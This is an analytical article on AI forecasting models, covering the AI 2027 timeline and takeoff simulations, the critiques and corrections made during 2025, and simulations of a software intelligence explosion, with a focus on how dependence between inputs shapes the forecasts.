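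The simulation converts the total into calendar time by letting AI speed up research as it crosses the gaps. If u is the fraction of the total already crossed, the program sets the speed of algorithmic progress, compared with 2024, at

$$V=m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{u}$$

Here m₀ is the speed when RE-Bench is saturated and m₁ is the speed when SC arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic had intended a formula with a weaker effect, and found the mistake later. The range for m₀ is 1.05 to 1.6. Lifland's median for m₁ is 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. The forecasters attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in compute. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so the overall pace is the average of V and 1.

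This feedback is unusual because V depends on the fraction of the total that AI has crossed, not on how many months of progress it has made. Suppose AI has made 12 months of progress since saturation. With median values for m₀ and m₁, algorithmic research is going about 3.2 times as fast as in 2024 if the total is 24 months, but only 1.4 times as fast if the total is 120 months. That may be reasonable, since an AI close to SC should be more useful than one far away. It also means that the feedback shortens every run by the same proportion if m₀ and m₁ stay the same. With median values, the calendar time is about 51% of the total, whether the total is two years or ten.

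The feedback therefore doesn't change the proportional effect of the correlation. It reduces the six-gap median from 44 to about 22 calendar months if the gaps are independent, and from 30 to about 15 if their correlation is 0.7. The calendar time depends less on m₁ than on the total. Raising m₁ from 2.5 to 40 reduces the calendar time from 74% of the total to about a third, whereas the total itself can vary more than thirtyfold.

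A slowdown breaks this proportionality. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that companies could not keep raising investment and hiring at the same rate for long without SC, so the growth of compute halves from 2029 and human-driven progress halves at about the same time. AI help softens the effect. Without it, the pace falls by half, but progress at three times the 2024 pace falls only to about 1.9 times. (*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that even half-speed exponential progress is implausible after 2028.)

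The slowdown makes the pace of research depend on the size of the gaps. Suppose RE-Bench is saturated at the start of 2027 and AI doesn't help with the research. If the gaps total 24 months, SC arrives at the start of 2029. If they total 48 months, the second 24 months of work take twice as long, so SC arrives at the start of 2033, six years after saturation instead of two.

Because the slowdown starts on a fixed date, any change that moves SC past 2029 also causes the slowdown to delay it further. This probably helps explain why, as titotal reports, removing the AI speedups makes Lifland's median four years later. It also makes the median later than the most likely year. In Lifland's original version of this method, the median was December 2028 and the most likely year was 2027.

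The two methods gave Lifland similar medians, August 2027 and December 2028, but this agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the methods were independent. Both use the same METR trend, the same probabilities for the shape of growth and similar assumptions about AI help. The "fast and cheap" delay in the first method is the cost-and-speed gap from the second, reduced by about half. Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for influences outside both models, had a median of 2030.

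### The takeoff forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from SC. They assume that it arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that training compute then stops growing. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people would need to reach it without AI help, then divide that time by the *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it.

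| Milestone | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone without AI help | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): as good as the best human researcher, but faster and more numerous | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
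| Artificial superintelligence (ASI): vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Between milestones, the multiplier rises exponentially. If it goes from M₀ to M₁, each year of unaided human research takes

$$\frac{1/M_0-1/M_1}{\ln(M_1/M_0)}$$

calendar years. The 19 years from SAR to SIAR shrink to about three and a half months, and the 95 years to ASI shrink to about two months.

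The human research times depend on each other in two ways. For the first gap, the forecasters weighed four cases. The first SC might already be a SAR, lack skills that are cheap to train, lack skills that are expensive to train, or have a limitation that only a scientific advance can remove. They replaced the last three cases with one lognormal distribution. Each simulation run therefore has a length for this gap but doesn't record which obstacle caused it, although a scientific obstacle might well tell us something about the later gaps.

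They then sampled a second quantity, A, the years people would need to get from an AI as good as the company's *median* researcher to a SAR. Its median is 5 years and its 80% interval is 1 to 25. They gave A a correlation of 0.8 with the first gap, mostly because the two periods overlap. They expected an AI as good as the median researcher to arrive up to three years of human research before SC, so A is roughly the first gap plus that lead.

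A negative dependence partly offsets this. If the first SC has unusually good research judgement, it has already covered more of the distance from the median researcher, so the lead is longer and the first gap is shorter. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention this dependence and use it to argue that A can't be close to zero, but they don't show how they reached 0.8.

No copula is needed for the next gap, because the program calculates it from A. By definition, the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large as the step from the median researcher to SAR, on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that every doubling of cumulative research multiplies the value of the AI's work by the same amount, so the second step needs twice as many doublings as the first. If there had been 10 years of research before the median-researcher milestone, the time from SAR to SIAR is

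$$(10+A)\left[\left(\frac{10+A}{10}\right)^2-1\right]$$

The step to ASI uses the same rule, except that the program also draws the size of the step. The median is 1.5 times the step from SAR to SIAR, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. Holding that size at 1.5, A has the following effect:

| A (years) | SAR to SIAR without AI help | Calendar time | SIAR to ASI without AI help | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
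| 1 | 2.3 years | 2 weeks | 4.4 years | 3 days |
| 5 | 19 years | 3.5 months | 80 years | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 60 years | 11 months | 560 years | 11 months |
| 25 | 390 years | 6 years | 18,000 years | 30 years |

The shared variable A has a very large influence because it effectively sets the returns to research. When A is large, each doubling of effort achieves little, and the penalty grows with every later step. This is why the forecast has a median of about one year from SC to ASI but an 80% interval that runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. If the program had drawn the two later gaps independently, with the same distributions, fewer runs would have had two very short gaps or two very long ones.

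### Multipliers without uncertainty

By contrast, the multipliers are the same in every run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation they had no time to fix. Their estimates of the multipliers were uncertain. They chose 25 for a SAR, but while two methods based on surveys of AI researchers gave 26 (90% interval 8 to 139) and 24 (5 to 112), a third, which multiplied a list of separate speedups, gave 417.

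Making the multipliers uncertain would have introduced another dependence, because each later multiplier is based on the one before it. The SIAR multiplier is 10 times the SAR's, and the ASI multiplier is 8 times the SIAR's. If a SAR speeds up research by a factor of only 8, the next two multipliers fall to 80 and 640, and the median gaps from SAR to ASI take about 17 months instead of about five. Drawing the three multipliers independently would miss most of this effect, since a low value for one would often be paired with a high value for another.

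The multiplier for SC has its own independence assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland combined five factors, including better use of computing power (1.5 to 3 times), smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and less waste (1.2 to 2), and reported a total of 5.8 with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Treating the five as independent gives that interval. If all five were high or low together, it would run from about 1.9 to 18.

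Multiplying the factors also assumes that each helps just as much when the others are present, but a survey of current and former employees of leading AI companies suggests otherwise. When asked directly how much 30 fast AI copies of every employee would speed up AI progress, they answered about 5 times on average. When they estimated the benefits separately, the product of their estimates averaged 14. One explanation is that the benefits overlap, since an experiment that researchers have debugged in advance already wastes less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this by judgement and gave the direct estimates more weight.

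### Conditioning on March 2027

A single date links the timelines forecast to the takeoff forecast. In estimating the gap between a superhuman coder (SC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most barriers that would make SAR infeasible in 2027 would also make SC infeasible then. Assuming that SC has arrived by March 2027 therefore rules out many of the scenarios in which SAR is hard to reach. They expect any remaining scientific problem to take people years rather than decades.

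The forecast handles this dependence between beliefs by conditioning instead of using a correlation coefficient. The argument is plausible, though stronger for some barriers than for others. Programs can be checked with pass-or-fail tests, but it is much harder to check whether a research idea was good. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this difference could be deep. They also suggest that research scientists, unlike research engineers, may have to learn efficiently from little data. Either barrier could delay a SAR without delaying SC.

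A takeoff forecast conditioned on one SC date also may not hold for other dates. Suppose that a forecaster puts March 2027 at the 25th percentile of SC dates, gives takeoff length an 80% interval from a quarter of its median to four times its median, and assumes a correlation of 0.7 between SC date and the logarithm of takeoff length. If the median takeoff is one year when SC arrives in March 2027, it is about 20 months over all SC dates and about 33 months when SC arrives at the 75th percentile of its dates.

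A reader who expects SC in the 2030s can't get a date for ASI by adding one year. The forecast has no distribution for later SC dates, and the timelines simulation doesn't pass its sampled gaps to the takeoff simulation. The AI Futures Project combined the two simulations in a single model at the end of 2025.

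## May to December 2025: Criticism and revision of the AI 2027 timeline model

The AI Futures Project offered rewards for finding mistakes in its work and paid $500 each to two critics of the timelines forecast, Peter Johnson and titotal. Johnson suggested or inspired a set of changes that Lifland made on 7 May 2025. titotal's critique followed in June, and Lifland and Kokotajlo answered it at length in December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

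### The May update

In an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland lists seven changes and how many months each added to the median date for a superhuman coder (SC). The table's second column separates changes in dependence from the rest.

| Change | Type | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress depends on total research effort, with diminishing returns | Feedback | +13 | +8 |
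| The chance of accelerating growth rises with the time horizon | Link between inputs | +5 | −1 |
| Software's starting share of AI progress becomes uncertain | Wider input | +3 | +2 |
| That share rises from 50% to 55% | New value | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast for the growth of research staff | New value | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast for the growth of compute | New value | 0 | +2 |
| The rate of acceleration becomes uncertain | Wider input | +1 | +1 |

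Together, the changes delayed the median of the time-horizon method by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps method by 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030. The separate effects in the columns add up to 21 and 13 months. Lifland estimated each effect from 5,000 simulation runs and warns that the figures are not precise to within a month or two. For distributions this wide, the median of 5,000 runs has a standard error of roughly a month, so the one-month effects may be noise. The changes may also interact, in which case their effects would not add up even with unlimited runs.

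A change to the feedback had the largest effect. The April program did not track how much research had already been done. In Lifland's May revision, labour and compute produce research effort, which accumulates. Each doubling of this accumulated effort yields the same amount of progress, so faster research also reaches harder problems sooner.

For example, suppose total research effort doubles every two years without AI help, and AI suddenly triples the rate at which new effort arrives. If software then progresses three times as fast, it is four years ahead of schedule after two years and eight years ahead after four. With diminishing returns, software is two years ahead after two years and 2.6 years ahead after four. The lead never exceeds 3.2 years, because total effort never exceeds three times what it would have been without AI. Sustaining the faster pace requires AI help to keep growing.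 It does in Lifland's model, but part of each increase only compensates for problems getting harder.

### Why one change had opposite effects

Lifland originally assigned a 45% probability in both methods to accelerating growth in time horizons, which he calls superexponential growth. In May he wrote that this probability "is not independent of the starting time horizon", because he found the arguments for acceleration stronger at longer horizons. He replaced the fixed probability with one that rises with the starting horizon, from below 45% at the then-current horizon to above 45% at long ones.

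In the revised time-horizon method, growth accelerates from the start in 25% of runs. titotal, who read the new code, found that growth eventually accelerates in about 90% of runs, and that the horizon at which acceleration begins is drawn at random. Runs that need very long horizons are therefore much less likely to go without acceleration than they were in the April version.

The effect on the median depends on which horizons a method covers. At Lifland's median inputs, the time-horizon method covers horizons from 15 minutes to 10 years. Without counting AI help, growth across that range takes 37 months if it accelerates immediately, but 54 months if it starts to accelerate only at a horizon of 8 hours. Delaying the acceleration therefore adds 17 months in this example, and the new schedule delays it in many runs.

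Benchmarks and gaps uses time horizons over a much shorter range. The calculation begins when AI saturates the RE-Bench benchmark, at a horizon of about 3 hours, and stops at about 90 hours, where the model switches to the other gaps. Lifland attributes the contrast to this later start, which skips the short horizons at which he had lowered the probability of acceleration.

The shorter range also limits how much the shape of growth can matter. If the first doubling takes 3 months, five doublings take 15 months under steady growth and about 12 if growth accelerates immediately. The reported effect of one month is too small to show that the change made SC earlier in this method. The same correction to a forecaster's beliefs can therefore matter a lot in one model and hardly at all in another.

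The two changes in dependence account for 18 of the 21 months in the time-horizon column but only 7 of the 13 in the benchmarks-and-gaps column. New forecasts of staff and compute growth explain much of the difference between the columns. These forecasts did not change the time-horizon method's median, probably because half its runs had reached SC by August 2027, before growth rates changed much. None of the seven changes altered the 0.7 correlation between the gaps.

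The latest dates moved further than the medians. In the time-horizon method, the 90th percentile went from 2039 to 2052, so if the new schedule sped up runs with very long horizons, the other changes delayed them by more.

### RE-Bench and the time-horizon path

titotal's critique ranges widely, but its most important point about dependence concerns benchmarks and gaps. For this method, the forecasters entered a date for the saturation of RE-Bench, the time horizon AI would have on that date, and the doubling time from then on. Yet the METR trend, which they used in the other method, already implies when AI will reach any given horizon. They had set several inputs separately although all of them describe one process.

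When titotal plotted the paths that these inputs imply, Lifland's steady-growth curve was far from METR's data. The curve made it look as though AI progress would stop for two years and then resume.

The conflict comes from a sudden drop in the median doubling time at saturation. titotal puts Lifland's median time to saturation at about 1.8 years, and Lifland's median horizon at that point is about 2.7 hours. Growing from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours takes three and a half doublings, so each takes about six months. After saturation, the median doubling time is three months.

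Part of this conflict comes from different definitions. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that benchmarks and gaps measures horizons against the speed of top experts, whereas METR measures them against human testers who were less expert and took longer. They guess that the same AI would have a horizon about five times as long on METR's scale. Saturation would then come at about 14 hours, and the doublings before it would take 3.7 months each, which is much closer to the trend. Even so, they expect the steady-growth curve to fit the historical data poorly.

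The problem remains in a Monte Carlo simulation even if the medians match. Lifland's 90th percentile for saturation is January 2031. If the horizon at saturation is still 14 hours on METR's scale, each doubling before that date takes about a year. But Lifland and Jurkovic describe no link between slow progress before saturation and slow progress after it, so a run can have one-year doublings until 2031 and three-month doublings immediately afterwards.

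Drawing a single growth rate and using it both before and after saturation would have avoided these runs. It would also have widened the forecast, because late saturation and slow progress afterwards both delay SC. Simply correlating the two inputs would have helped, but a shared growth rate lets a forecaster check the whole path against METR's data.

titotal found a related problem in the three-month doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic had lowered it from 4.5 months partly because growth might already have accelerated by the time of saturation. They then used the lower figure in every run, including those that assume growth never accelerates. This input should have depended on which hypothesis the run had drawn, but the forecasters had averaged it over all of them. At 4.5 months, the five doublings would take 22.5 months instead of 15, again leaving out AI help.

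Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that this was not ideal. They say that keeping the doubling time the same would have made little difference, because time horizons don't play a large part in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. That seems too dismissive, since the time-horizon gap has a median of 18 months, more than twice the median of any other gap in Lifland's forecast.

The gap for engineering complexity has a similar inconsistency. Lifland estimated it by assuming horizons would be doubling every three months once AI could do month-long tasks. In runs where growth accelerates, the doubling time would by then be well under two months, so the gap should be smaller. The reply concedes that this criticism "might be true".

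The forecasters also largely accepted that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose, and attributed its presence partly to lack of time. They left it out of the replacement model.

### Today's horizon and today's doubling time

Another of titotal's objections concerns the accelerating curve itself. Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When one reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still in 2026. To titotal, this was a sign that the curve needed much better justification than Lifland and Jurkovic had given it.

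Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the starting doubling time. They argue that progress accelerates because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so the doubling time depends on the horizon rather than the date. A lower starting horizon should therefore come with a longer starting doubling time.

If today's horizon were 3.75 minutes, two doublings below 15 minutes, today's doubling time would have to be 5.6 months for it to fall to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reached 15 minutes. The horizon would then become infinite after 56 months instead of 45, because the two extra doublings would take 11 months.

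This answers the objection for someone who shares the forecasters' view of why growth accelerates. It also means that they explain the dependence but don't build it into the program, so when a user changes either input, the other stays the same. Similarly, Lifland's new schedule begins at the current horizon by default, so he tells users who lower the horizon to extend the schedule too.

titotal also wanted the starting horizon to be uncertain, since METR's measurement has a wide margin of error. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected this to have little effect. If they had added the uncertainty, their own argument would require a negative correlation in the accelerating runs, with low starting horizons going with long doubling times.

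### The interpolation error

The critique also led to the discovery of a mistake in how the model fed AI progress back into research speed. titotal ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it put the speed of AI research in 2022 at about 0.6. On this scale, 1 is meant to be the speed of research without AI, so a value below 1 would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic estimated that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

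The program was interpolating the wrong quantity. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow exponentially on the way to SC, on the assumption that going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% speed-up is about as hard as going from 50% to 100%. With m₀ and m₁ again as the speeds at the start and at SC, and u as the fraction of the way covered, the formula should have been

$$V=1+(m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_1-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{u}$$

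The program's formula agrees with the April formula at both ends but not in between. In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which the speed is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at SC. Halfway to SC, the April formula gives 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The program therefore overstated AI's contribution for most of the way to SC.

Correcting the formula makes the median SC date about nine months later. A rough calculation gives a similar delay of about eight months. In a median run, the time-horizon method required about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If algorithms account for half of progress, that much progress takes about 31 months with the faulty formula and 39 with the intended one.

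This is nearly twice the effect of linking acceleration to the time horizon, and it involves no change to the forecasters' inputs. To get the same delay from the faulty formula, Lifland would have had to lower his estimate of how much an SC speeds up algorithmic research from 8.5 times to about 4 times. A reader could not have found the problem from the table of inputs alone, because both speeds in it were the ones Lifland intended.

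The mistake had also made it harder to judge the other inputs. With the faulty formula, the accelerating version of the model matched METR's historical data badly, while the steady-growth version seemed to match it fairly well, but only because two errors partly cancelled. The steady-growth version's doubling time of about 4.5 months was too short for the years before 2024, and the formula understated the speed of past research.

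After the correction, the accelerating version fits better. The steady version misses the three earliest data points but does better from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the improved fit of the accelerating version is largely luck, since they had not tested the model on past data before publishing it. They also collected six people's estimates of the research speedup from earlier AI models, which were roughly consistent with the corrected formula. Because these estimates are also judgements, the comparison tests whether the forecasters' beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true.

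Their reply mentions a smaller fault of the same kind. The starting speed of 1.1 was an estimate of AI's benefit compared with having no AI, but the program applied it to the pace of progress in 2024. AI was already making research 3% to 8% faster that year, so the model counted some of the help twice.

### Speed and number of copies

Another December correction concerns the requirement for 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast. In April, Lifland had mainly estimated how long a 30-fold fall in cost would take, then considered how much faster the agents would also become.

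He now thinks he should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies. The two requirements compete for the same chips. An agent that generates text twice as fast uses twice as much computing power per second, so a company can run only half as many. But if an agent becomes faster by needing less text for each task, the number of agents doesn't fall. The time needed therefore depends on how agents become faster.

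Lifland's corrected calculation treats a tenfold increase in agents' speed as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in their number. The whole requirement is then equivalent to 30 × 30², or 27,000, times as much parallel labour. Achieving this would take 0.7 years at the rate of improvement on RE-Bench, or 1.9 years at the rate in Epoch AI's price data. His April estimate had a median of 6.9 months. He and Jurkovic don't report how much the correction would change the SC date.

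### What remained in dispute

Together, the interpolation fix and the May changes move the median of the time-horizon method to November 2029, 27 months later than in April, and lower the probability of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this a substantial change, but maintain that 2027 was still plausible and that publishing the model was worthwhile. titotal thinks that people should not base decisions on a model unless it has strong conceptual support or a good record on existing data, and that this one had neither.

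The main disagreement about the forecast itself is over accelerating growth. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's data. Both matched past data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The simulation samples many input values but includes only one kind of accelerating curve, so its interval leaves out much of this uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that many curves fit the data.

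They nevertheless think they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. One reason is that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon on METR's definition, which steady doubling can never reach. They also argue that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some of these tasks should improve at many others.

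Lifland tested the second argument by estimating how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, he got estimates implying that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years gave 30%. The horizon therefore seems to affect the rate of acceleration as well as its probability. The April model used a rate of 10% at every horizon. Lifland calls his estimates rough and doesn't regard them as strong evidence.

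titotal also suspected double counting. At the model's median settings, accelerating growth takes the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, even without AI help. Five weeks is too short for much new data or computing power, so titotal wondered whether the forecasters were picturing AI-driven research, which the model adds separately.

The recent speed-up in METR's data is unlikely to cause double counting, because the forecasters estimated that AI had made research less than 10% faster by early 2025. But most of the case for acceleration rests on judgement about much longer horizons. If that judgement already accounts for research help from very capable AIs, the same effect enters the forecast twice.

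## 2025: Simulations of a software intelligence explosion

A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any growth in computing power. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) that this could happen because feedback from automated research might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how fast and large such an explosion would be in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025).

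Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They compare this to AI 2027's superhuman coder. Compute then stays fixed, and each run draws four inputs:

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
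| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel research, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits has a uniform distribution, and the other three inputs have log-uniform distributions. A year of recent progress is about one order of magnitude of effective compute, so the limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

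### Why progress accelerates when r is above 1

Davidson and Houlden add compute for experiments to the research law introduced earlier. Research input is proportional to L^α × C^(1−α), where L is cognitive labour, C is compute for experiments and α is the weight of labour. They define

$$p=\lambda\alpha,\qquad r=\frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

This r counts only the returns to cognitive labour, so it is α times the earlier ratio λ/β.

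Software "doubles" when it improves by as much as running twice as many AI researchers would. With AI doing all the research, a doubling of software therefore doubles L, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β, or 2^(p/r). The next doubling takes

$$2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the one before.

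Software can't keep improving forever, so r falls by the same amount after every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software. An explosion that begins with r above 1 therefore speeds up until r reaches 1, then slows down.

### One run at the median inputs

Before the simulation starts, software doubles every three months and accounts for half of AI progress. A year of overall progress is therefore equivalent to eight doublings of software, and a limit 11 years away is 88 doublings away. (A footnote in the paper gives four doublings per year, but then even the farthest limit would allow only eight years of progress, and the published results include runs with more than ten.)

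An eightfold speed-up reduces the first doubling from three months to 11.4 days. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. The run then goes roughly as follows:

| Doublings so far | Time since the start | r | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 11.4 days |
| 15 | 4.7 months | 1.0 | 8.6 days |
| 24 | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 9.7 days |
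| 35 | just under 12 months | 0.72 | 17 days |

The first year brings about 4.4 years of overall progress. Most of that comes from the initial speed-up, because later acceleration never raises the pace by more than about a third.

Across all their runs, Davidson and Houlden found a 57% chance that the explosion produces at least three years of progress in one year, and an 18% chance that it produces at least ten. They estimate a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

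Three years of progress in one year requires r to start at about 1 or higher when the other inputs are at their medians, and r starts that high in 58% of draws. Ten years of progress in one year requires both a high r and distant limits, so this is the result for which dependence between the inputs matters.

### Independent draws of r and p

Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently. In an appendix, they explain why they don't instead draw the underlying quantities, λα and β, independently and calculate r from them, which might seem more natural. They argue that the best evidence is about r itself, so a run with a high p should also have a high β, just as a high λ should go with a high β in the earlier example.

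This amounts to correlated sampling of p and β. With the ranges used, the logarithms of p and β have a correlation of about 0.53. If the program instead drew p and β independently from the same distributions, the standard deviation of the logarithm of r would be a third larger. About a tenth of the runs would have r above 3.6, the top of the intended range, and another tenth would have r below 0.4. Choosing which inputs to draw is therefore a decision about dependence, even if the program contains no correlation coefficient.

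The appendix makes a good case for drawing r rather than β. It doesn't address whether r is related to the initial speed-up or to the distance to the limits.

### Links with the limits and the initial speed-up

Elsewhere, the paper does give reasons for such links. Davidson and Houlden point out that if full automation makes research 30 times faster, slightly weaker AI may already have made it ten times faster and used up the easiest improvements. Software would then be closer to its limits, and r would be lower. This suggests that runs with a large initial speed-up should tend to have a low r and start close to the limits.

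Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this in a variant where the speed-up builds gradually over five years. Runs with a larger final speed-up use up more improvements along the way, so the simulation itself creates the negative link. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% in the comparison run to 32%, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the link, because the variant also starts with a higher r (median 1.7) and limits three years farther away. They think those changes probably explain the increase.

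The variant's inputs also suggest a positive link between r and the distance to the limits. Suppose r starts at 1.7 and AI uses up three years' worth of improvements before it fully automates research. Under the rule that r falls steadily to zero at the limits, r will then be 1.13 if the limits were nine years away at the start and 1.43 if they were 19 years away. This alone would justify a correlation of only about 0.1, but a forecaster might choose a stronger one because both inputs depend on how many good algorithms remain to be found.

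With the initial speed-up and p held at their medians, ten years of progress in one year requires r to start at about 1.5 if the limits are 16 years away, 1.9 if they are 12 years away and more than 2 if they are 11 years away. It is impossible if they are ten years away or less. With independent draws, about 18% of runs meet these conditions, which matches the published figure. Using a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7 raises the share to about 28%, while a correlation of 0.1 adds little more than one percentage point to the independent result. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes in either case.

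### How wide the range for the limits should be

Readers of the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, mostly objected to the simulation's range for the limits. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that a learning algorithm better than the brain's could make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient, and one reader asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

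The range also contains an assumption about dependence. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people, such as better data and better coordination. Multiplying the seven low guesses gives the bottom of the total range, 4 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, and multiplying the seven high guesses gives the top, 14 orders of magnitude.

This range would result if all seven guesses were too low together or too high together. If each were log-uniform within its own range and independent of the others, the 80% interval for the total would be about 7 to 11 orders of magnitude. With perfect dependence, it would be 5 to 13. Davidson and Houlden then lowered the top from 14 to 10, partly because some of the gains might overlap. The wide range is easier to defend than the narrow one, since they think the guesses are rough and may share errors.

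### Estimating the ratio and its parts

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate λ, β and r from records of research. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input, which gives λ/β if both have been growing steadily. Other methods fit λ and β separately, by regression or with a statistical model that allows for random jumps in progress.

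Separate estimates require data in which the growth rate of research input varies. Erdil and colleagues found that the available data is often too poor for this. A useful measure of research input should at least predict progress better than a model in which research has no effect (λ = 0), but in many cases none of the measures they tried clearly did.

The ratio is therefore easier to estimate than its parts, but only if the law holds and the modeller has measured the right input. If λ were zero, dividing one growth rate by the other would still give a number, but it would be meaningless. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers may miss other causes of progress, such as the growth of compute for experiments. They also note that a count covering only the leading projects in a new field can grow far faster than a broader one.

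Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the simple method to AI. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year, and measure input growth as the average growth of research staff and compute, weighted by spending. The weights are unknown, but both inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the average is the same whatever the weights, and the ratio is 1.

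Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that imply quite different ratios. For example, growth of 2.5-fold a year implies a ratio of 0.8, while tenfold growth implies 2.1.

### Compute bottlenecks as a shared cause

Because staff and compute have both grown steadily, the overall ratio is easy to calculate, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Their separate contributions matter for a software intelligence explosion, in which labour grows and compute doesn't. Davidson and Houlden assume that α, the weight of labour, is 0.5. Applying that weight to Cunningham and colleagues' ratio gives an r of 0.5, or 1.0 after adjusting for the way Davidson and Houlden count doublings of software.

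An error in α would affect several inputs at once. Davidson and Houlden calculate the effect of 30 times as many researchers, each 30 times as fast, as 30^(αλ) × 30^α. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, as in their median case, changing α has the following results:

| Weight of labour, α | Initial speed-up | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 59 | 1.8 | 0.45 |

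This is a strong positive link between r and the initial speed-up, and it opposes the negative link from using up easy improvements. The overall sign is unclear, but independent sampling would require the two effects to cancel, and there is no particular reason to think they do. Making α a shared variable would represent the positive link directly, and the gradual variant already represents the negative one.

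It is also uncertain how well labour can replace compute. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, extra labour can raise research input without limit. If labour and compute instead combine like the tasks in Davidson's 2023 model, with ρ = −0.5 and equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour raises research input 3.7-fold rather than 30-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than fourfold. The effective weight of labour also falls from 0.5 to 0.03, so r drops far below 1 and the explosion never starts.

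Cunningham and colleagues review the evidence on this question. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu estimated how well labour and compute replace each other from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues found the same year that algorithms improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If so, part of the past progress in software depended on growing compute, and an r estimated from that period may be too high for a future in which compute is fixed.

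Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help modellers jointly estimate α and the substitutability of labour and compute, instead of assuming them.

### A calibration that uses the whole loop

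Cunningham and colleagues don't simulate an explosion. They ask whether AI progress is already *self-sustaining*, meaning that it would accelerate even if companies added no more people or compute. An improvement in software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves software. Progress is self-sustaining if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

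Here ε_{C,A} is the response of capabilities to software efficiency, and ε_{R,C} is the response of research effort to capabilities. The measure of capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The relationship between the index and training compute gives an estimate of 6.5 for ε_{C,A}. With λ/β equal to 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

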